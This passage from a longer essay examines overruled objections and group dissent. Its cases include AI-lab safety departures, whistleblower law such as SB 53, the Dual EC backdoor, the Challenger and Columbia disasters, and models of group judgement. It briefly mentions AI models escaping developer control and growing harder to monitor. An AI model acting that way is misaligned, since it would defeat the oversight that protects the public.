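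The reason Robinson gave for leaving was that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. This fits neither of Pinder and Harlos's kinds of silence, because he doesn't describe fear and clearly hadn't come to accept the situation as normal. Objections can be lost this way even when every manager would have listened. Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company. He also disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which shows that he wanted a wide audience but doesn't affect his argument.

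### Leaving without the model

When safety staff leave an AI company, they take their skills and reputations with them but leave behind the model and computing power. Replacing those may cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so they have to persuade investors before they can persuade users.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Over 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and already had the computing power. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left. No safety team has had a comparable offer, and a board would worry much less about a dozen researchers threatening to leave.

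The best-known exit over safety came at the end of 2020, when Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision, which Hirschman would call voice, is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and show that your own vision works.

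People who think this corrected an error can point to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023, which requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a careful company makes its competitors look bad until they copy it. Anthropic also gave OpenAI's unhappy safety researchers another place to work. Leike moved there in 2024, as did John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

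Critics answer that Anthropic became another company racing to build the same dangerous technology. A new developer has to raise enormous sums, and its investors expect it to keep up with competitors. By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon complained that the company's theory of being the responsible competitor had left it "locked in a race". Marks, who stayed, agreed that fear of competitors keeps the companies building.

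OpenAI also lost many of its internal critics, as the Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the months before August 2024. Most of them left long after the Amodeis did, so Anthropic isn't to blame for the whole loss, but a rival that valued their skills must have made it easier to leave.

The evidence on copying is also not clear-cut, because OpenAI might have published its framework without Anthropic's example. METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea behind these safety policies and was promoting it to several companies, and governments were asking for something similar before an international summit in November 2023. We can't observe what OpenAI would have done without Anthropic, since the two companies have been reacting to each other since 2021.

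Anthropic's founding probably improved some published safety practices and also sped up the competition. Which effect mattered more depends largely on how much slower the other companies would have gone without Anthropic, and on whether its safety research was worth the added competitive pressure. People who know the industry well disagree about both.

### What the law protected in December 2026

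Most whistleblower laws protect people who report rule-breaking. California's general statute, for instance, covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law. It offers little protection to an engineer who thinks a test is legal but bad. Newer laws and proposals go somewhat further.

| Source of protection | Whom it covers | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
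| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
| Companies' own policies | Mostly their staff | Whatever the policy says, often including breaches of company rules |

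SB 53 is the law that matters most to OpenAI and Anthropic, since both are based in San Francisco. It defines a "frontier developer" as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

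A covered employee can report such a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. These rules guarantee an objector more attention than most IETF participants can expect, but they cover only objections about catastrophe.

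The act leaves out many people who might notice a problem, including contractors and engineers whose jobs have nothing to do with safety incidents. It also doesn't protect people who go to a newspaper or an outside research group.

The European directive covers more people. It protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities, and the EU's AI Office has an online channel that accepts anonymous ones. It protects public disclosures only in limited cases, such as when an earlier report produced no proper response in time or the public is in imminent danger. The directive works through each member state's law, so it probably offers little to someone employed in California.

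The American bill would protect employees who report concerns to regulators, Congress or their managers, and would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" letter proposed, because an employee could report a serious danger without naming a law the company had broken.

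Companies can promise more than the law requires, including protection for technical disagreements that no statute covers. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns. But each company writes its own policy, investigates complaints and decides whether it has kept its promises.

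A technical disagreement that alleges no illegality is therefore protected only when the danger is grave enough, and protection sometimes depends on how the employee words the objection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who says "We skipped a test that our framework promises" is reporting a breach. If she says "We ran the test, but it can't detect the problem", she has to show reasonable cause to believe that this creates a catastrophic danger. The second statement may well be more important. She might have a better case in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, and relying on a useless test arguably breaks that rule.

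It is not clear that any of this would have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. All three probably worked closely enough on safety for SB 53 to cover them, but the law protects only certain kinds of reports to certain recipients, and METR and Greenblatt are not among those recipients. If one of the researchers had told a manager about a catastrophic danger and could show that this contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its account in court, with evidence that the public has not seen.

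## What followed when objections were overruled

The researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned that AI models were getting harder to monitor, and it may take years to learn how accurate that warning was. Some older disputes, about ciphers and space shuttles, are over, so one can compare what the objectors said with what happened.

### Who gets remembered

NASA had two warnings about launching the space shuttle Challenger in the cold on 28 January 1986. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, feared that cold rubber seals would leak. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it couldn't assure NASA that it was safe to launch with ice on the pad. A seal leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission found that the ice had not caused the accident. Few people have heard about the ice warning, while engineering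 courses still teach the one about the seals.

People mostly remember overruled objectors who turned out to be right. Suppose that one overruled objection in ten is correct, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that people are 36 times as likely to remember a correct one. Among the remembered objections, the odds are

(1 ÷ 9) × 36 = 4

or four correct objections for every mistaken one. Someone who studied only the famous cases would think that overruled objectors are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Both inputs are invented, but the error always runs in this direction if correct objections are easier to remember. A fairer set of cases has to include objectors who were wrong and objectors who won.

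### A random-number generator with a possible trapdoor

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make secret keys. They collect a little true randomness and stretch it with a formula called a pseudorandom generator. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate all its later output. The NSA designed one of these generators, Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST published it in 2006 as one of four generators in a standard.

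Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. A computer can quickly add a point to itself s times, which gives the point sP, even when s is enormous. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work back from sP to s. If s is the generator's secret state and x( ) means a point's horizontal coordinate, each step calculates

output = x(sQ)

next state = x(sP)

and releases all but 16 bits of the output.

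Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, explain what can go wrong. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a secret number d for which P = dQ. From one output, that person can work out the point sQ and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, so anyone who knows d can predict all later output. Finding the 16 missing bits takes at most 65,536 guesses. When a browser connects to a website, some of the random numbers are sent unencrypted and others become secret keys, so an eavesdropper who knows d can often work out the keys from the unencrypted numbers.

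Outsiders could prove that whoever chose P and Q might have d, but they couldn't tell whether anyone did, because P and Q don't reveal it.

### The warnings and the replies

John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who was working on the standard with him, replied that Q was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. Anyone with that private key could easily calculate d. Johnson added that Q could also be generated another way, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said ten years later that he hadn't seen why this mattered.

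By January 2005, two people at the cryptography company Certicom had discovered the trapdoor and begun to patent ways of using and avoiding it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the trapdoor that year to the American committee drafting a parallel standard. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted devices already using them to be able to pass certification.

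In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper about a different flaw. The generator's output wasn't random enough. Two Dutch researchers strengthened his attack in May. Releasing fewer bits at each step would have reduced this bias and made the trapdoor impractical to use. NIST published the standard in June without that change. It added an appendix on how users could generate their own points, but advised them to use the NSA's, which certification required.

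Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the trapdoor at a large cryptography conference in August 2007. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier told readers of Wired not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the generator because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers.

NIST's reply was true but didn't answer Shumow and Ferguson's objection. They had shown that somebody *could* have the numbers, which anyone could check. NIST addressed whether somebody actually had them, and no outsider could have produced evidence of that.

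In September 2013 the New York Times, ProPublica and the Guardian reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to the Times, NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST told people to stop using the generator, and in 2015 it published a version of the standard without it. The proof is still incomplete because nobody has published d, but few cryptographers doubt that the NSA had it.

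The NSA has said little in its defence. Richard George, who had been technical director of its defensive branch, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use. He had not expected anyone else to choose something so ugly and slow, and had told NIST that other people could use any points they liked. His explanation may be sincere, but it doesn't account for the order to Johnson to keep quiet. It is also hard to reconcile with a Reuters report that the NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its BSAFE software.

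### What the trapdoor did

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen joined a larger team that tested how useful the trapdoor would be in practice. Since they didn't know the NSA's d, they put their own points into four pieces of encryption software and attacked the modified versions. One version of BSAFE took at most about 2.4 seconds to break on a small computer cluster, and another took about an hour. In OpenSSL, a bug stopped Dual EC from working, and apparently nobody had complained, so it probably had no users there. More than 50 certified products included Dual EC, but no one knows how many customers relied on it or whose messages the NSA read.

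The clearest known harm came when someone else used the design. In December 2015 Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen devices, which companies used to encrypt traffic between offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) showed that an intruder had replaced one of the Dual EC points, which allowed whoever chose the new point to decrypt that traffic just by listening. Juniper had meant to pass Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a bug exposed the raw output.

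Dual EC made the sabotage easy to hide, because the intruder only had to swap one random-looking number for another. It wasn't the only cause of the breach, since an intruder who can change a company's code has many ways to sabotage it.

### How NIST explained its decision

NIST asked for an outside review in 2014. The reviewers' separate reports appear in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). One reviewer, Edward Felten of Princeton, wrote that NIST had failed to exercise independent judgement. At the time NIST had no elliptic-curve expert on staff, and its few cryptographers spent most of their effort on the generators they knew best. They trusted the NSA, which had helped strengthen earlier standards and which the law required NIST to consult. They also thought a trapdoor was unlikely, and the Defense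 Department was already using the algorithm.

NIST's staff admitted to the reviewers that they had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. They also said that people had raised the problem repeatedly but nobody had kept proper track of it.

Felten thought NIST had acted in good faith. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called the agency negligent and said he couldn't rule out complicity because he hadn't seen the original documents. He also rejected the argument that changing the points would have broken existing devices, since two computers can communicate while using different random-number generators.

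### Challenger

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the steel segments of Challenger's boosters. When the rocket lit, the joint flexed, and the rubber had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower. On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers expected the rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight hot gas had blown past a ring and left the worst soot anyone had seen. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F.

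NASA's managers challenged the data. Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, one of the warmest, so damage didn't seem to follow temperature. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed to tests in which a ring had lost three times as much rubber as on any flight and still sealed. There was also a second ring behind the first. He objected to Thiokol inventing a new temperature limit the night before a launch. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, the most worried of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness".

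Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, without asking the engineers to vote. Boisjoly and his boss both testified that they had felt required that night to prove the rocket wasn't ready to fly, although normally a contractor had to show that it was.

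The engineers had a stronger case than the one they presented. They had discussed the flights with damage and left out those without. The commission later put all the flights together and found ring damage on all four launches below 65°F, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

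or about one in 300. The commission chose the 65°F line after seeing the data, so the calculation overstates the case somewhat. Even so, a chart of every flight would have been much harder to dismiss than the two flights that the call kept returning to.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out to study managerial misconduct, but in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argues that the managers broke no rules. Her account differs from the usual one, in which managers under schedule pressure silenced engineers who knew the shuttle would explode. Thiokol and NASA had found damaged rings on several earlier flights, analysed them each time and agreed that the risk was acceptable. Each safe return made the next damage seem more ordinary, a process Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance. Boisjoly's colleagues had taken part in those reviews, and by the standards they all shared, an argument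 without numbers was weak.

Vaughan makes the managers' behaviour much easier to understand. But her account suggests that a group can suppress an objection by following its rules, if the rules require data that nobody has. Mulloy and his colleagues heard the engineers and gave them reasons. But NASA was about to launch at a temperature far outside its experience, so the lack of data was itself a reason to wait. The officials with final authority over the launch never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected, because the managers below them considered the matter settled.

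### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see what it had done to the wing. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit. The accident investigators later counted three separate requests for pictures, none of which succeeded.

Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, asked who needed the pictures and found no one with a formal requirement for them, so NASA dropped one request that was already under way. Her reasons were that foam had hit shuttles on many flights without causing a disaster, a respected specialist had told managers this strike wasn't dangerous, and she believed the crew couldn't have repaired serious damage anyway. The engineers had sent their request through the wrong channel, and she apparently didn't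 know it came from them.

The engineers needed evidence of damage to get the pictures, but they needed the pictures to find that evidence. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it, because he didn't want to bypass his superiors. Pinder and Harlos would call this quiescence. On 1 February, hot gas entered a hole in the wing during re-entry, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

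Rocha and his colleagues were asking for pictures, a much smaller request than cancelling a launch. The investigators concluded that if NASA had discovered the hole early enough, it might have been able to rescue the crew with another shuttle. If there was a 2% chance of fatal damage and a 25% chance that a rescue would work, the pictures offered a 0.5% chance of saving seven people, in return for turning the shuttle and losing a little of the crew's time. The 2% and 25% are guesses, but even if both were several times too high, the pictures would still have been worth taking.

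### An objection that prevailed

After Dual EC, foreign cryptographers were less willing to take the NSA's word. In the summer of 2013, shortly before the newspaper reports, the agency had published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small, cheap devices. In 2014 the American delegation proposed them to ISO as international standards. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* notes that the NSA had published them without the security analysis and design explanation that cryptographers normally expect.

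The NSA said it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit its ciphers, Simon and Speck, and it had approved their strongest versions for protecting American national-security systems. Its critics wanted to know how it had chosen the design. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, complained that the agency kept refusing to say. After strong opposition, the NSA released what it called a design rationale in 2017, but Ashur and Luykx thought many questions remained open. ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018, after three and a half years of argument.

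The objectors may not have prevented anything bad. Nobody has published a practical attack on the full ciphers, which are simple and have little room to hide a trapdoor like Dual EC's. But the objectors argued that the NSA hadn't justified its design, and ISO's members accepted that as a reason to refuse, without requiring proof of a trapdoor. The burden of proof was on the people who wanted to go ahead, as it was supposed to be at NASA.

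Refusing Simon and Speck caused fairly little difficulty, because ISO already had two other ciphers for small devices. Google, which had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on low-cost phones, designed an alternative. The objectors' victory was only partial. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO published standards that November for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses.

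### Twenty-six years of suspicion

The elliptic curves that NIST recommended in 2000 also came from the NSA. They include P-256, which helps secure much of the web. The NSA made each curve by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function and using the result to set the curve's shape. The hash stops a designer from picking a particular curve, but the designer can keep trying seeds until one produces a curve with a weakness they can exploit. Felten (2014) explained that if one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could expect to find one after about a million seeds. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analysed how much computation an attacker would need for this kind of sabotage.

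NIST couldn't establish where the seeds for its FIPS 186-4 elliptic curves came from. It told a researcher in 2019 that it had no documents about the seeds, according to letters in MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The best explanation anyone had was a story that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and then forgotten the wording.

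Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the company's Claude model had traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number generator that the NSA had started from a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result. The seed for P-256, for example, comes from a clock reading of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

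This drastically limits how much the NSA could have cheated. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency had been free to choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that each one produced, it would have had

63,000,000 × 16 ≈ 1 billion

options, or about 2^30. In 2017 Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to plant a weak curve that used 2^70 options, a trillion times as many. The discovery rules that out.

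A billion tries would still be enough to find a weakness that affected one curve in a million, as in Felten's example, but a weakness that common would probably have turned up in 25 years of public research. A small puzzle also remains, because Valsorda found no good explanation for why roughly half of the seeds that passed the known tests never appeared in the standard. Most cryptographers had trusted the curves before the discovery, and the remaining doubters now have much less reason to doubt them.

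Valsorda thinks the suspicion itself damaged confidence in sound encryption. The NSA could have prevented most of this by explaining the seeds in 2000, and NIST could have generated new ones in public.

In the 1970s the NSA helped shorten the key of an older American cipher, DES, to 56 bits and change some of its internal tables, without explaining the changes. Critics were suspicious of both. The new tables turned out to protect DES against an attack that outside researchers didn't discover until years later. But the critics were right that the short key was a weakness, and by the mid-1990s attackers could try every possible key. In his 2014 report, Preneel noted that NIST didn't withdraw support for DES until 2004.

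### Eight objections compared

| Claim | Evidence at the time | Who decided | Cost of the decision | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever chose Dual EC's points could predict its output | Proof that a trapdoor was possible, but not that anyone had the key | NIST, relying on the NSA | Breakable encryption in an unknown number of products | 7 years to a warning, 9 to removal |
| Challenger's cold seals could leak | Worst soot on the coldest flight, but damage on a warm one too | Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA | Seven lives and a shuttle | 32 months until shuttles flew again, with a new joint |
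| Ice could damage Challenger | Ice on the pad, with uncertain effects | NASA | None known | None needed |
| Engineers needed pictures of Columbia's wing | Film of the foam strike | NASA's mission managers | A chance to save seven people | Too late for the crew, 29 months until the next flight |
| The NSA hadn't justified Simon and Speck | Missing explanations, no known break | ISO's national members, who agreed | A little lost convenience | No sign that any is needed |
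| The NSA could have chosen weak curves | Unexplained seeds, no known weakness | NIST, relying on the NSA | Lasting distrust | 26 years to an explanation |
| DES's key was too short | Estimates of the cost of trying every key | NIST's predecessor, advised by the NSA | Weak encryption, with unknown losses | 27 years to withdrawal |
| DES's altered tables hid a weakness | Unexplained changes | NIST's predecessor, advised by the NSA | None, since the changes helped | None needed |

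These cases show that overruling a correct objection can be disastrous, and that the precaution the objectors wanted was sometimes easy to take. NIST could have replaced Q, and NASA could have taken the pictures. The cases also show how hard it is to tell sound suspicions from unsound ones when the only evidence is that a choice wasn't explained. The NSA supplied unexplained numbers for both Dual EC and the curves, and it probably sabotaged the first set but not the second. The objection to Dual EC was stronger because it didn't depend on undiscovered mathematics. Still, a rule against unexplained numbers would have dealt with both objections with little effort, and nobody would have had to judge the NSA's motives.

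The table can't be used to estimate the average cost of overruling or suppressing an objection, because the eight cases weren't chosen at random. It also leaves out most of the objections that worked. If Thiokol's managers had held firm, NASA would have launched on a warmer day, and hardly anyone would now know whether the engineers had saved seven lives or caused a needless delay.

Even a random sample could mislead, because a few disasters may account for nearly all the losses. If one overruled objection in 10,000 led to a $10 billion disaster and the rest cost nothing, the average cost would be $1 million. A researcher who followed 100 objections chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding no disasters and estimating the average at zero, while one who studied only famous cases would estimate it in the billions.

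Better figures would have to come from records made before people know who was right. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the 2014 reviewers, suggested that NIST log every comment on a draft standard and how it resolved each one, as software projects do with bugs. He wanted to keep concerns from being overlooked. Ten years later, someone could use the same log to count how many rejected comments had been correct, including those everybody had forgotten.

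## When dissent improves a group's decisions and when it harms them

A log like the one Lipner suggested would take about ten years to produce an answer. Models and laboratory experiments are quicker, and the researcher knows from the start which option is right, so nobody can dispute afterwards who was right. However, their groups are much simpler than a standards committee or a safety team.

### Eleven judges

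The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest of these models in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he considered a majority vote between two options and made simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. Competence here means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and independence means that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

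Suppose eleven engineers vote on whether a design is safe, and each is right 60% of the time. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of eleven. With 101 such engineers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

This looks bad for a lone dissenter. If ten of the eleven call the design safe, and neither answer was more likely beforehand, the odds that the ten are right are

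(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(10 − 1) ≈ 38

to one. But that counts ten separate judgements. If the ten all took their opinion from one colleague, while the dissenter worked alone, there are only two judgements and the odds are even.

Shared errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose all eleven engineers judge independently half the time and rely on the same source the other half, and that source is right 60% of the time. Their majority is then right about 68% of the time, instead of the 75% it would reach if they always judged independently. Adding more engineers cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

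Real experts probably share many errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Eleven cryptographers who read the same papers know more about cryptography than eleven strangers, but one misleading paper can fool them all. If a problem is so misleading that each has only a 40% chance of getting it right, their majority gets it right about 25% of the time, and a larger group does even worse.

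Some evidence of this comes from biomedicine. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018) describes research on published claims about how drugs affect genes, in which the scientists who had written about a claim counted as its community. Claims from centralised communities were much less likely to replicate, which the researchers attributed to experiments that weren't independent.

### How a group of honest people can all be wrong

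People on a mailing list usually see each other's answers before giving their own, unlike Condorcet's voters. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies people who decide one after another and can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose a design is equally likely to be safe or flawed. Each engineer runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, then announces a verdict.

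1. The first engineer announces what her test showed.
2. If the second engineer's test agrees with her verdict, he says the same. If it doesn't, his evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third engineer does best to go along with them, whatever her own test showed. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the two disagree, they cancel out and she is in the position of the first engineer.

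The chances after two verdicts are

both right: (2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

both wrong: (1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

and the remaining 2/9 is a disagreement, after which the process starts again. Right and wrong outcomes therefore end up in the ratio 5 to 2, and the group settles on the wrong answer 2 times in 7, or 29% of the time. One engineer who trusted her own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so a hundred engineers in a row do hardly better than one. If eleven of them had written down their test results before hearing from anyone and then voted, they would have been wrong only 12% of the time.

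In this model, people who join late sincerely think the majority is probably right, unlike the ten engineers who hid their doubts. But their support adds no new evidence, so a chair who receives 20 messages backing a draft can't tell whether they reflect 20 independent judgements or two.

A group is less likely to reach a wrong outcome if it makes a small change, which is for undecided people to report their own evidence instead of tossing a coin. The Noisy Channel's *Information Cascades Revisited* (2012) puts the chance of a wrong outcome at one in five when they do. Sharing the evidence itself helps more. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when everyone can see earlier test results, a long enough run of contrary results will reverse a mistake. Resnick in effect recommends this in advising IETF chairs to ask for reasons instead of counting supporters.

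Zollman's review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) reports that groups in laboratory experiments fail to use all the information their members hold, much as the theory predicts. Some people ignore the crowd and act on their own evidence, which helps everyone who decides after them. In theory, one person with strong enough evidence can end a wrong cascade, but in one experiment such evidence didn't always end it. An engineer with a working attack may therefore have trouble persuading a group that has made up its mind.

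### Keeping an unpopular option alive

The discussion so far has assumed that evidence arrives whatever people believe. But researchers choose what to test, so an idea that everyone has given up on produces no more data. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman explained this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with an example of four medical researchers.

Four researchers are comparing a new treatment with a well-understood old one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two think it is worth testing. The new treatment is in fact better, but both testers get slightly unlucky results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment were worse than if it were better. Once all four have heard both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and nobody tests the new treatment again. More work on the old treatment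 reveals nothing about the new one, so they never find out that it is better. This happens 16% of the time.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been 56%, and she would have carried on. Zollman simulated larger groups and found the same pattern. Groups in which everyone saw all the results settled on an answer much faster but chose the worse option more often than groups in which each person saw only two neighbours' results.

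People have cited Zollman's finding that limiting communication can help a group reach the right answer as a reason for scientists to communicate less, or to be a bit dogmatic. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other settings and found that the benefit mostly disappears. Zollman had compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time, with 1,000 trials per person per round, so the better option averaged only one extra success per thousand trials, while luck typically moves the count by about 16. When the better option succeeded 51% of the time, limiting communication in a group of ten improved the chance of a right answer by less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% it made no difference.

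Larger groups also had less to gain from a sparse network. With 100 people and Zollman's original settings, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The sparsely connected group was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

Limiting communication therefore helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. An argument about whether a program leaks memory is far from meeting these conditions. A few teams using noisy tests to compare two ways of training a safer AI model might meet them, though nobody has measured this. Rosenstock and colleagues also thought it odd to hide data when data are scarce. They preferred to share all the data while a few stubborn people keep testing the unpopular option, or to require more evidence before anyone drops it. They cite another model in which some participants are only trying to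 sway the rest, as a company might in a standards group. Better-connected groups did better in that model.

In all the models examined, a group needs diverse beliefs for a while before it agrees. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) likewise finds that wanting to act like one's neighbours generally makes people less likely to choose the better option. But the group must eventually agree if it is to benefit from what it has learned, and until then some people are working on the worse option. Each of them bears the loss alone while everyone shares the benefit, so too few will volunteer.

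Groups can get some of the benefits of both quick convergence and a wide search by dividing the work. In a field experiment in *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020), 733 programmers competed to write an algorithm. Those who could see each other's unfinished code converged quickly on the best recent version, while those who worked separately tried a much wider range of approaches. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) models a world in which the best option changes over time. In the model, close-knit groups that exchanged information only occasionally did much better than a single close-knit network. Software forks that still share security fixes are a little like these groups.

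### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A group without dissent might appoint someone to supply it. The Catholic Church did this in 1587, when it gave an official, the devil's advocate, the job of arguing against candidates for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that pretended dissent works as well as real dissent, and tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

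In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person, in steps of $75,000. Every participant favoured less than $150,000. Each then read messages that seemed to come from the other three but were scripted by the researchers. In some groups, all three agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for a high award, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases.

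Participants who faced a sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their own position. The exercise seems to have helped the second group convince themselves that their original position was right.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and afterwards each participant proposed solutions. The devil's advocate's real opinion was unknown in one version, opposed to the assigned position in another, and the same as it in the third. None of the three versions improved the solutions. Sincere dissent did, even though the devil's advocate in the third version was known to hold the same belief as the sincere dissenter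 and gave the same arguments, differing only in having been asked to play a role. Nemeth suspects that people don't bother to engage with someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether a group reached a correct decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, whose own experiment comes next, cite two reviews in which having someone play devil's advocate did improve group decisions. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members really disagreed and one of them also had to play devil's advocate.

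An assigned critic may therefore be better than none but worse than a sincere one. The difference probably matters most for questions of judgement, such as how much money to award for an injury. If an engineer assigned to attack a system breaks in, she has shown that it is vulnerable, whether or not she was sincere.

Something similar may happen when AI models deliberate in groups. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) reports a test on two older models in which researchers temporarily made some group members disagree. This helped groups of gpt-4o-mini, but it helped groups of gemini-2.5-flash only when the models revised their beliefs as well as their wording.

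### Groups whose members know different things

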